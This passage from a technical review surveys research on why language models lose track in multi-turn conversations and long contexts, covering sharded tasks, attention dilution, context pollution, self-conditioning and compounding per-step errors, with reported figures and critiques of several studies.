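These are averages over the nine models, which differed a lot. GPT-4o fell from 96% to 63% on the five-sentence limit, GPT-4o-mini from 93% to 24%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 96% to 89%.

This result doesn't fit well with the idea that models lose the task while their style holds. A five-sentence limit is a matter of style and the reservation is almost entirely task state, yet the models kept track of the reservation much better. The style limit was much harder to keep, though, because the last question was meant to draw a long answer, while the reservation task only asked for three values the user had stated outright. The result is still good evidence that a style instruction from the first turn can fail when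 a later request encourages a different style.

Length by itself explained little here too. Accuracy on the five-sentence limit varied without a clear trend between five and eleven turns. The number of tools mattered more. Accuracy fell from 98% in conversations involving two tools to 64% in those involving five.

The reservation scores may be slightly too low. In one of Myung's examples, the user books for 7 pm and mentions that a friend booked for 6 pm, but the answer listed as correct is 6 pm. Either the columns are swapped or the label is wrong. GPT-5 produced the labels, and people checked only a sample.

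### Is the simulated user to blame?

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) disputes Laban and Hayashi's diagnosis of the problem. The simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption. If the model answers "three hours" before the user mentions the melting, the user just sends the next shard. Liu and colleagues argue that guessing early is sensible for a model whose training rewards helpful answers and often penalises evasive ones. The model then treats the user's next message as a sign that the guess was fine, when the user meant it as a correction. On this view, the model can still do the task but has misinterpreted what the user wants.

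They split the model's behaviour into two parts. If $C$ is the conversation so far, $I$ is something the user might want and $R$ is the model's response, then

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C)$$

$P(I \mid C)$ is the inference part, or how likely the model is to read the conversation as a request for $I$. $P(R \mid I)$ is the execution part, or how likely it is to give response $R$ once it has settled on $I$. Suppose a model gets the snowball problem right 95% of the time when it understands it, but understands it only 60% of the time after five messages. If a misunderstanding always leads to a wrong answer, the model will succeed 57% of the time, even though its arithmetic hasn't gotten worse.

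The formula assumes that once the model has interpreted the user's request correctly, the rest of the conversation stops affecting its answer. That is a large assumption, because a model could do that and still reuse a wrong number from one of its earlier replies.

Liu and colleagues also argue that bigger or better-trained models can't solve the problem, because users leave out information that no model can recover. This may be true of many real conversations, but it doesn't fit the experiment. By the last turn of a sharded conversation, the user has provided everything, and the pieces are sufficient, since models kept 95% of their performance when they got them in one message (CONCAT). The recent results on Code are also hard to reconcile with the claim that better models won't help. Liu and colleagues cite a "remarkably constant" degradation of about 60% across models in the original data,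 but models kept roughly 60% of their performance and lost about 40%.

This reply doesn't refute the narrower point about misreading the user, because in CONCAT the model hasn't answered yet and so can't mistake the user's silence for approval. CONCAT shows that nothing is missing from the user's messages, but it can't show whether the model fails because it misinterprets them or because its own earlier replies interfere.

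Liu and colleagues' solution is a *mediator*, a language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request. The model doing the task then answers that request. To guide the mediator, they gave another model five examples per task, each pairing a failed conversation with the full instruction, and had it write general rules. One rule is that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution isn't satisfied with it.

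| Model | One message | Several turns | Several turns with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | over 90% | 49% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 95% | 61% | 82% |

These are averages over the four pass-or-fail tasks, with the shards in a logical order so that a jumbled order couldn't cause confusion. The mediator recovered just over half of the loss. It helped most on Actions, where GPT-5.2 went from 36% to 76%. With GPT-4o-mini, two simpler methods did much worse. Summarising the conversation gave 55%, and Mem0, a memory system that stores facts and retrieves them later, gave 57%. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the models remembered the facts but didn't know how the user wanted to apply them.

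I don't think the mediator result settles the question, because the rewriting both clarifies the request and hides the model's earlier answers from the model doing the task. One of the generated rules for the mediator is to collect details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses, which is close to building a CONCAT message automatically. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether simply joining the user's messages would have worked as well. The mediator's success also suggests that the conversation contained the necessary information, since a language model could often recover the request when that was its only task.

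Real users behave differently from the simulated one, but that may not make things easier for the model. Some users would notice a wrong assumption and correct it, but others couldn't, such as those who asked for a database query because they can't write one. Laban expects losses with real users to be larger, partly because people change their minds.

Chen and colleagues tested that last possibility. In one of their examples, a user is buying four bags, considers two, and then either switches to two or stays with four. Average accuracy over several turns was 55.4% when the user considered no change, 49.9% when the user accepted the change and 47.4% when the user rejected it. Surprisingly, accuracy was lowest after a rejected change, which leaves the task as it was. Some of the drop isn't due to the number of turns, because adding a rejected change to a single complete message also lowered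 accuracy, from 91.7% to 84.2%.

There is less evidence from real users. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on threads of questions from real patients. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Sharding can't explain these drops because the questions weren't split into pieces, but a patient's second question may be harder than the first.

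## Is the harm done by the length of the history or by what it contains?

There are two main explanations for why a long history makes the next reply worse. One is that adding text makes everything in the history harder to use, even if the added text is harmless. The other is that particular passages mislead the model, such as a wrong answer it gave three turns ago. In the Edinburgh booking, the misleading passage would be the old date of 12 March. That conversation is so short that the first explanation could hardly apply.

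The right fix depends on whether length or content causes the harm. If it is length, removing any unneeded text should help. If it is content, removing harmless text will achieve little, and one bad reply could spoil even a short conversation.

### How attention thins out

When a model writes a token, it draws on the earlier tokens through a mechanism called *attention*. It gives each earlier token $j$ a score $s_j$ for relevance, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. With $n$ earlier tokens, the share of token $i$ is

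$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

Every token adds to the softmax denominator, so even irrelevant text takes a little attention away from everything else, an effect called *attention dilution*. Suppose one token contains the date the model needs and scores 5, while all the others score 0. Since $e^5$ is about 148, the date gets 60% of the attention among 100 other tokens, but only 1.5% among 10,000. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every token's share shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens.

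Real models use many sets of scores at once and can learn to score relevant tokens higher, so we can't use the formula to work out how large the effect is in a particular model. However, in measurements reported in *LaPA²* (2025), the share of attention that went to a fixed opening passage fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as the text after it grew.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) links dilution to wrong answers. The researchers trained a small model to name the document that answers a query, then gave it up to 10,000 documents at once, or about a million tokens. As the collection grew, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. On one set of queries, the model's accuracy fell from 95.8% at about 45,000 tokens to 0.2% at a million. Adjusting the attention formula for length and limiting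 how many documents some layers could attend to raised accuracy at a million tokens to 20.0%, which is good evidence that dilution caused part of the drop.

Dilution didn't cause all of the drop. The score of a conventional search tool built on the same small model also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%, because a larger collection contains more documents that look almost right. The model had also trained on only 256 documents at a time. Dilution may be why a frontier model gets a date wrong in a chat, but that is still conjecture.

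### Lost in the middle

The position of information in the input can also matter. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information in the middle of a long input less well than at the beginning or end, an effect they called "lost in the middle". *FocuSFT* (2026) describes a matching pattern in attention, which favours the two ends whether or not they are relevant. The first few tokens often act as *attention sinks*, which absorb attention when nothing else seems relevant.

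The pattern varies with the model and its training. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that further training on long texts reduced the effect in one model. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) reports that, at 32,000 tokens, three models made the best use of evidence in the last tenth of the input and got little from evidence at the beginning or in the middle. This would be bad for conversations, where users often state their requirements first.

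In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied length, position and content separately. They put a school arithmetic problem in the middle or at the end of an input of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens, and tested nine models on 50 problems per condition. When the rest of the input consisted of similar problems with worked solutions, an older model, MiMo-v2-Flash, scored lower with the problem in the middle than at the end, by 12 points at 8,000 tokens and 88 points at 64,000. For three of the four newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, scores for the two positions stayed within 6 points of each other at every length.

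But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four newer models scored 16 to 56 points lower in the middle. Even at 8,000 tokens, GLM-5.1 fell from 100% to 64%. The length and position were the same as before, so the content must have caused the difference. Several unanswered problems in a row probably make it less clear which one the model should answer. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. Many of the errors in the middle were therefore probably correct answers to the wrong problem. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token input brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal accuracy, so they could still do the arithmetic.

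### Does length hurt when nothing distracts the model?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out distraction and failure to find the information. They put the facts for a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on them fell by 24%. Accuracy also fell when blank space replaced the essays, even when all the blank space came first and the facts and question were next to each other.

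In one version of the experiment, Du and colleagues *masked* the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy on short programming problems dropped from 57% to 7%. Dilution can't explain this, because masked tokens take no share of attention. Masking did, however, leave the facts just as far from the question. Du and colleagues attribute the drop to a bias about position that models learn in training, but they didn't test that explanation. Distance can't explain the version where the facts were right beside the question, so there may be more than one cause.

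Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the two models in the masking test, are small and old. Blank space mostly did much less harm to the larger models in the study, which are also now old. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic, 3 on programming and 1 on multiple-choice questions, and it still added numbers perfectly. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on arithmetic. The figures for Claude are hard to trust because the rows for two different tasks are identical. Length alone can therefore harm some models' performance, but by 2025 the effect was already small in the better ones.

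### What happens when models see less of the history

If long histories are harmful, cutting them should improve replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 350 real conversations of five to ten turns, where people asked for help with things like code, essays and homework. GPT-5.2 and three small open models wrote new answers to every user message after the first, with the full history and with each of four reduced versions. GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

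| What the model saw besides the current message | Models whose answers were comparable in quality to those with the full history |
|---|---|
| The user's earlier messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 3 of 4 |
| Only the user's earlier messages | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 |

The summaries and the last exchange often worked as well as the full history, with about an eighth of the context. One reason is that 36.4% of the user's messages after the first were self-contained, such as a request to describe an imaginary Christopher Nolan film. Others referred only to the previous exchange.

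This shows that much of the history was unnecessary, but not that it was harmful. Summaries did sometimes work better than the full history, and they made the answers about 25% shorter. In one case, the user asked for a short test function after an earlier reply that contained a large piece of code. The model wrote the function when it was given summaries, but when it was given the full history it reused the old code and never wrote the function.

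The earlier replies in this test came from the original conversations, so the models were mostly reading another model's words. In a second test, the models read their own earlier replies instead. Two of the small models did better without these replies, but GPT-5.2 still wrote better answers with them. This is some evidence that a stronger model benefits more from its history, though it comes from only one strong model.

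### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues also looked for *context pollution*, where errors or wrong assumptions in a model's earlier replies carry over into later ones. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 729 replies by GPT-5.2, and it found pollution in 104 of them (14.3%), across 59 of the 150 conversations. In the most common type, GPT-5.2 continued with an earlier approach even though the user had asked for something else. Carried-over code and invented facts were nearly as common.

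The paper's main example is a switch between UMAP and t-SNE, two methods for drawing complicated data as a flat map. A user asks for a function that plots some data with UMAP, and GPT-5.2 writes one that uses a formula called Jaccard distance to measure how far apart two items are. Later the user asks for t-SNE instead. The model's t-SNE code still uses Jaccard distance when it is given the full history, but leaves that setting out when it is given only the user's messages.

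Huang and colleagues call the leftover setting a bug because, they say, scikit-learn, the code library involved, can't combine it with t-SNE. This is doubtful, since the library's t-SNE accepts many distance formulas, and Jaccard distance suits yes-or-no data whichever method draws the map. The example does show that the model copied a choice from its earlier reply, but the choice may have been sensible to keep. If a programmer can disagree with the researchers and the judge about what counts as pollution, the 14% figure is only a rough estimate. The researchers checked only some of the flagged replies themselves.

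In a clearer example, a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote a paper about child narrators that included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, which both have adult narrators. When the user asked for an abstract and supplied a text that mentioned neither book, the model included both again. It left them out when the conversation didn't contain its earlier reply.

To test whether length was responsible, Huang and colleagues used the 96 polluted replies of the three most common types. They replaced every earlier reply in each conversation with unrelated text of the same length, then had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no pollution in any of the new answers.

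This test is less convincing than its result suggests. Pollution means copying something bad from an earlier reply, so removing the earlier replies made it nearly impossible. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the same history. The test shows that these errors depended on the content of the history, but it doesn't show whether the new answers were good, or how much of the overall loss in long conversations comes from pollution.

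### Replacing replies without shortening the history

Li, Li and colleagues used sharded conversations, whose tasks have correct answers, to answer that question. They took 2,973 finished conversations and replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", leaving the user's messages unchanged. The model then generated its last reply again. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.550 to 0.577.

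Replacing the replies removed misleading content but also shortened the history. So for 264 of the conversations, another version repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply.

| What replaced the earlier replies | Change in score, same 264 conversations |
|---|---|
| Short neutral text | +0.069 |
| Neutral text as long as the original | +0.068 |

If length had been causing the harm, restoring the length should have cancelled the gain, but it made almost no difference. The content of the replies must therefore have mattered. The result doesn't quite rule out an effect of length, because the uncertainty around the difference allows for a loss of up to about four points. A repeated word is also easier to ignore than real text, and these conversations are too short to support conclusions about histories of 100,000 tokens.

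The model's earlier replies also explain only part of what it loses in a sharded conversation. The gap between FULL and SHARDED averaged about 0.19 across the five models, and removing the earlier replies raised scores by an average of 0.027, only about a seventh of that gap. DeepSeek V3.2 lowers the average gain because its score fell by 0.149 without its earlier replies. The other four models gained about 0.07 on average, roughly two-fifths of their gap.

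The cause of the rest is unclear. The model still received the task in pieces, with an acknowledgement after each one, and may have treated the last message as the only one that needed an answer. This would fit the argument in *Intent Mismatch* that models misread what the user wants.

### The same change helps some conversations and spoils others

Removing earlier replies raised scores by 0.223 on Actions but lowered them by 0.133 on Code. Earlier code is probably useful as a draft, so a model that can't see it has to start again. A command for a software tool is short enough to rewrite from the user's messages, and an old command with a wrong value in it does more harm than good.

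On the pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). The net gain was 108 conversations out of 1,924, or 5.6 points, which is smaller than those percentages suggest because there were more than twice as many successes as failures. Some outcomes would have changed by chance, even at temperature zero. Chance affects the two percentages more than the average success rate, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the average.

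Li, Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time to find out which ones mattered. They selected 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with a single message. After each replacement, the model rewrote all its later replies to the same user messages. In 151 of the conversations (63.7%), at least one replacement improved the final score, and in 100 of those more than one did. Of all the replacements, 31.5% improved the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it.

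The 63.7% is less impressive than it looks. The researchers picked conversations that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each. If every new attempt had a 15% chance of doing better by luck alone, six attempts would produce at least one improvement in 62% of conversations. The main analysis has no reruns with the replies unchanged, so we don't know the real chance. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, 43 gave the same kind of result all three times. Some replies therefore seem to matter consistently, but we can't tell from the study how many.

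A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no correlation with the effect of replacing it (-0.005), so the replies that mattered weren't just the latest ones.

The researchers also found no single sign inside the model that replacing a reply would help. In Qwen3-14B, which they examined on three of the tasks, helpful replacements changed internal activations more than neutral ones did in like-for-like comparisons. But how much attention the model had paid to a reply didn't predict whether replacing it would help. Shifts in attention among earlier replies were a significant predictor only on Actions, and how far a change spread through the model's later activations was significant only on Code. If dilution were the main problem in these conversations, attention would probably have been a better predictor.

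### At what length does length itself matter?

In conversations of a few thousand tokens, the content of the history explains more of the harm than its length does, but even seemingly harmless text can do some. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five recent models hard problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, or after one unrelated problem and its answer. The extra text usually made the models reason less before answering, by up to 74%. The models found their first answer almost as quickly as they did without the extra text, but spent much less time checking it.

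Accuracy usually fell by less than reasoning length did. After an unrelated problem, Gemini 3 Flash Preview cut its reasoning on science questions by 74%, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. Kimi K2 Thinking's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 73.2%, and gpt-oss-120b's fell from 78.3% to 57.6% after the Shakespeare. The extra text doesn't seem to have misled the models, since they mentioned it in their reasoning only to dismiss it. A few hundred tokens shortened one model's reasoning by 18%, and longer passages shortened it further. Rodionov and colleagues don't know why extra text has this effect. Li, Li and colleagues could easily have missed it, because their cap of 1,000 tokens left little room for long reasoning.

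From tens of thousands of tokens up to about 200,000, the answer depends on the model and the task. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, removed up to three-quarters of the input while keeping everything needed for the answer. One test hides simple facts, such as who is in which room, among up to 32,000 tokens of old books. These were the scores, from 0 to 1:

| Model | Full input | Only irrelevant text removed | Middle removed regardless of content |
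|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.31 |

The irrelevant text hurt the two weaker models but hardly affected the two stronger ones. The averages understate any effect, since a quarter of the problems had no irrelevant text to begin with. But the stronger models also showed no clear gain on a second test, in which they had to follow links through a network in inputs of up to 200,000 tokens. The last column shows that studies that shorten inputs carelessly can be misleading, because removing the middle often removes the answer and makes a shorter input look much worse than it is.

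Recent models still have trouble at these lengths when they have to use most of the input. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 starts to do worse beyond about 40,000 tokens on OOLONG, a test that involves counting and comparing items across a whole document. Longer documents also contain more items, so the decline isn't due to length alone. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) similarly reports that several frontier models did well on basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but their scores collapsed when the tasks got harder.

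In an ordinary chat with a strong model, a wrong or outdated passage is a more likely cause than length. Length alone is a more plausible cause for smaller models with tens of thousands of tokens of history. Dilution measurably affects a small search model near a million tokens, but that is weak evidence about frontier models, which have much more training on long inputs.

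## Why does a running result go wrong when every step is easy?

An earlier wrong reply can mislead a model, but that doesn't explain the first mistake. Models also lose track of tasks with no unclear requests, changes of plan or hard steps, such as keeping a running total. The simplest explanation is that small error rates add up over many steps.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and never corrects a mistake. The chance that it gets two steps right is $p \times p$, and the chance that it gets $t$ steps right is

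$$P(t) = p^t$$

To find the number of steps $H$ that the model can complete with a success rate of $s$, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* calls $H$ the *horizon length*. For a model that gets 99% of steps right, the horizon at a success rate of 50% is $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99$, or about 69 steps. For a model that gets 99.9% of steps right, it is about 693.

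| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 105 |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete about ten times as many steps before going wrong. On a test of single short questions, this improvement would appear as a rise from 99% to 99.9%, which looks like very little progress.

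In this model, the *per-step error rate*, the chance of an error at a given step, is constant. If it is 1%, the success rate still falls from 99% after one step to 37% after 100. So a falling success rate, like the falling scores in *CoReflect*, doesn't prove that a language model gets worse as it goes along.

Recent models still have trouble with long chains of steps. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) built 105 computer administration tasks, each divided into segments. Each segment starts from what the last one left behind, and a run ends at the first failure. None of the six models they tested, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, completed half the tasks. Even a low failure rate per segment can lead to a result like this. If each task had six equally hard segments, a model that passed each segment 89% of the time would complete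 only about half the tasks.

### What a success curve can hide

The error rate is hard to infer from a success curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tried this with data from METR, a research group that measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. A constant chance of failure per human-minute fitted the data well, which would give each model a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Ord later concluded instead that the chance of failure declines as a task goes on.

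*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't support that conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate per step on half its tasks and 1% on the other half. At the first step, the average error rate is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the runs without a mistake are on the easier tasks, so the average among those runs is about 2.2%. The average has fallen by more than half, even though the error rate on each task stayed the same.

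Running each task more than once can help show whether the error rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, completing a ten-minute task twice in a row is as likely as completing a twenty-minute task of the same kind once. If errors become more likely later in a task, completing the short task twice is more likely. When Zhao applied this idea to METR's data, no model showed a clear fall in its error rate within tasks. For the five strongest models in an older release of the data, the error rate seemed to rise. In a newer release, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. Longer tasks may also be harder for models than expected from how long people take, which would look the same as a rising error rate. Experiments that check every step avoid much of this guesswork.

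### Keeping a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common words a whole number from -99 to 99. At each turn, the user sent one or more words, and the model had to look up their numbers, add them to the running total and reply with the new total. In one example, "alarm" and "coach" stood for 88 and -31, making the total 57. The next words, "doubt" and "cable", stood for -64 and -32, which brought the total to -39.

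The researchers designed the task to separate *execution* (carrying out a plan) from *planning* (deciding what to do). The user's words are the plan and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs, so the model only has to execute.

With one word per turn and no reasoning before the answer, all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would be enough to cause that.

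The models were nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They did somewhat worse when they had to keep a running total of numbers the user supplied, and worse still when they also had to look up the numbers. The difficulty seems to come from carrying a result forward while doing something else.

Sinha and colleagues also measured accuracy at each turn. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a slip that carried into later totals counted as only one mistake. Accuracy still fell as the conversation went on, which means the model was making new mistakes more often.

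### Self-conditioning

The rise could have come from the growing length of the history or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which they controlled the share of wrong answers, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone did them some harm. The largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect with a correct history. But all of these models, including the largest, became less accurate as the number of wrong answers in the history increased. A model's tendency to make more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones is called *self-conditioning*.

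A likely reason is that language models learn to continue text in the most plausible way. After many correct totals, the most plausible next total is a correct one, but after many wrong totals it may be another wrong one. The same tendency is useful when a user gives examples of what they want. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from the text they receive, which would explain why they don't escape the effect, but the experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

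Self-conditioning differs from context pollution, because the earlier mistakes make new ones more likely even when the model isn't copying anything from them.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that, within a single long answer, changing how much of a model's earlier text was correct changed its later accuracy. Longer text also reduced accuracy, even when the share of errors stayed the same.

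It is harder to say how much self-conditioning matters in practical work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to try. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out another limit of the original experiment, where the mistakes existed only in the history. If an agent has changed a file by mistake, correcting the history doesn't correct the file.

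### Does thinking first remove the effect?

Thinking before each answer removed self-conditioning in the running-total task. At turn 100, the accuracy of Qwen3 models with thinking turned on stayed the same however many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step didn't have this effect. The Qwen3 models were trained to think using *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. That may have made them less likely to continue whatever pattern appears in the conversation.

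The software also removed the models' earlier thinking from the history, and their new thinking didn't refer to their earlier answers. They may have ignored those answers and added up all the words again, in which case a wrong total wouldn't affect later ones.

Thinking doesn't protect models as well on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to check those solutions before writing their own. The table shows average scores on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

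| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The two strongest models lost only two or three points, but gpt-oss-20b lost about two-thirds of its score. Most models still did worse when told outright that the solution was wrong. On a puzzle that requires making 24 from four numbers, the solutions models wrote after seeing the wrong one were closer to it in structure than those they wrote without seeing it.

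This shows that a model can think, know that an earlier attempt is wrong and still be influenced by it. A running total takes seconds to recalculate, but on a difficult problem the model has to look for an approach, and the wrong solution provides one. The effect isn't quite self-conditioning, because the wrong solutions came from a selected group of models and often weren't the tested model's own.

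### Why reasoning models still fail in sharded conversations

Reasoning models did no better than others in Laban and Hayashi's sharded conversations, where the user explains a task in pieces. This is surprising, given how well thinking works for a running total. DeepSeek-R1 could add up more than 100 words' worth of numbers in one turn, but it kept only 61% of its single-message performance in the sharded conversations.

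Part of the answer is probably that the two tests require different things. In the running-total task, the user gives exact instructions in every message, and later messages never change the right answer to an earlier one. In the snowball problem, the model also has to decide whether the user has finished explaining. More thinking helps the model carry out a clear request, but it can't supply a detail the user hasn't mentioned yet.

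That doesn't account for the last turn, when the user has supplied everything. A reasoning model could then ignore its earlier answers and start again, as the Qwen3 models seem to have done with the total. But it may not recognise that it needs to, or its earlier solution may influence the new one, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. This explanation fits the results, but they don't prove it, because no study here has run both kinds of task on the same models with thinking turned on and off.

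### A counter that fails when irrelevant text appears

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, looked at which part of a simple task goes wrong first. The task is to keep a ledger of 400 records, which arrive one per message. Each record has a short code, two numbers to add and a random string to copy. The model has to do three things:

- process the current record by writing its code in capitals and adding its two numbers
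- say whether the same code appeared earlier
- write a counter that goes up by one with every record

Serval graded these separately at every step, and the history always contained the model's own answers, right or wrong. The main tests used Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, in 20 runs on each of two computers.

The counter was perfect, with no errors in 8,000 steps on either computer. Then Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record. These are the results from one of the computers:

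| | Records only | Irrelevant text before each record |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a counter error | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Errors in processing the current record | 0.77% | 0.58% |
| Typical prompt length at step 100 | 5,860 tokens | 6,668 tokens |

The counter failed in every run and rarely recovered, so more than 60% of its values were wrong. The error rate on the current record barely changed, although the uncertainty is large enough that it could have risen moderately. An overall score would have hidden this difference.

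Length is an unlikely cause, because the irrelevant text appeared only with the current record and never built up in the history. Serval also tested relevant text by listing all the codes seen so far before each record. The model got better at recognising repeats, but the counter again failed in every run, typically by step 18. With a similar list of made-up codes, the counter failed about as often and as early.

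To find out how the model was counting, Serval replaced one of its counter values at around step 100 with a number ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs were correct again within two steps. The model therefore seems to have relied on the last number in the history instead of counting the records again, though the test can't show exactly how it did so.

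This failure differs from self-conditioning because the model's error rate didn't rise. After the change, the model still added one correctly at every step. By Sinha and colleagues' measure it would have made no new mistakes, yet every later count was wrong. One early error can ruin a long task even if the model is just as reliable afterwards.

An exact reminder at every step also prevented all counter errors when the irrelevant text was present, while neutral text of the same length didn't help. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. In 5 of the 15 runs where Serval could test it, the counter never became correct again.

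The model got worse at recognising repeated codes as the run went on. The chance of a first error rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. But the model tended to miss repeats from 150 or 300 steps back, which can only occur late in a run. It missed repeats from 5 or 40 steps back no more often than before. It also wrongly reported new codes as repeats more often, perhaps because it had seen so many codes by then. Some of the rise in the error rate therefore came from later steps being harder.

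These results come from one artificial task and one family of small models, and they varied with model size. Even without any added text, the counter failed in 14 of 20 runs with a 4B model, never with the 14B version, and in 2 of 20 with Qwen3-32B. Adding one is about the easiest possible update, which is probably why this counter lasted 400 steps while Qwen3-32B's running total usually went wrong within 15.

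### Computing a hash in 196 steps

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested a much stricter task. The model, gpt-oss-120b, had to compute an MD5 hash, a 32-character fingerprint that can be made from any text. MD5 scrambles four large numbers over 64 rounds, and one wrong digit at any point gives a completely different result. Software tools did all the arithmetic, but the model had to call them 196 times in the right order and pass the correct numbers from each call to the next.

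At 99% accuracy per call, the $p^t$ formula predicts that 14% of runs would succeed. With one provider, the model got the right hash in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer (62%), which corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call.

The 62% success rate leaves out 71 runs with the same provider that never produced an answer. Some were early test runs that the researchers abandoned, but others lost track of the task by stopping too soon or getting stuck in a loop. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the rate to 20%, so the true figure lies between 20% and 62%. With a second provider, the same model produced only two answers, and both were wrong.

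Pai and Xian could compute every correct value themselves, so they could find the exact call where each run went wrong. The most common new error came at the end of a round, when the four numbers have to swap places. None of the errors came from the tools. Seven of the longer runs also skipped rounds 40 to 47, which no successful run did.

In another version, additional copies of the model did the arithmetic instead of the tools, trying each calculation three times and taking a majority vote. When these runs failed, it was still overwhelmingly because the main model had passed on a wrong number, and they still failed when all the arithmetic was corrected. This agrees with the running-total experiment, where carrying the result was harder than either operation.

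Success also collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from the history. Putting the same words into the model's visible replies didn't help, and the runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Having the information in the history therefore doesn't seem to be enough. The model may have learned in training to look for its reasoning in a separate part of the input.

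The Qwen3 models, by contrast, kept a running total well without their earlier thinking, possibly because each reply in that task contains the whole state in a single number. In MD5, the history also contains all the numbers, but the model has to identify which of the four is which.

### Why it helps to write the state down

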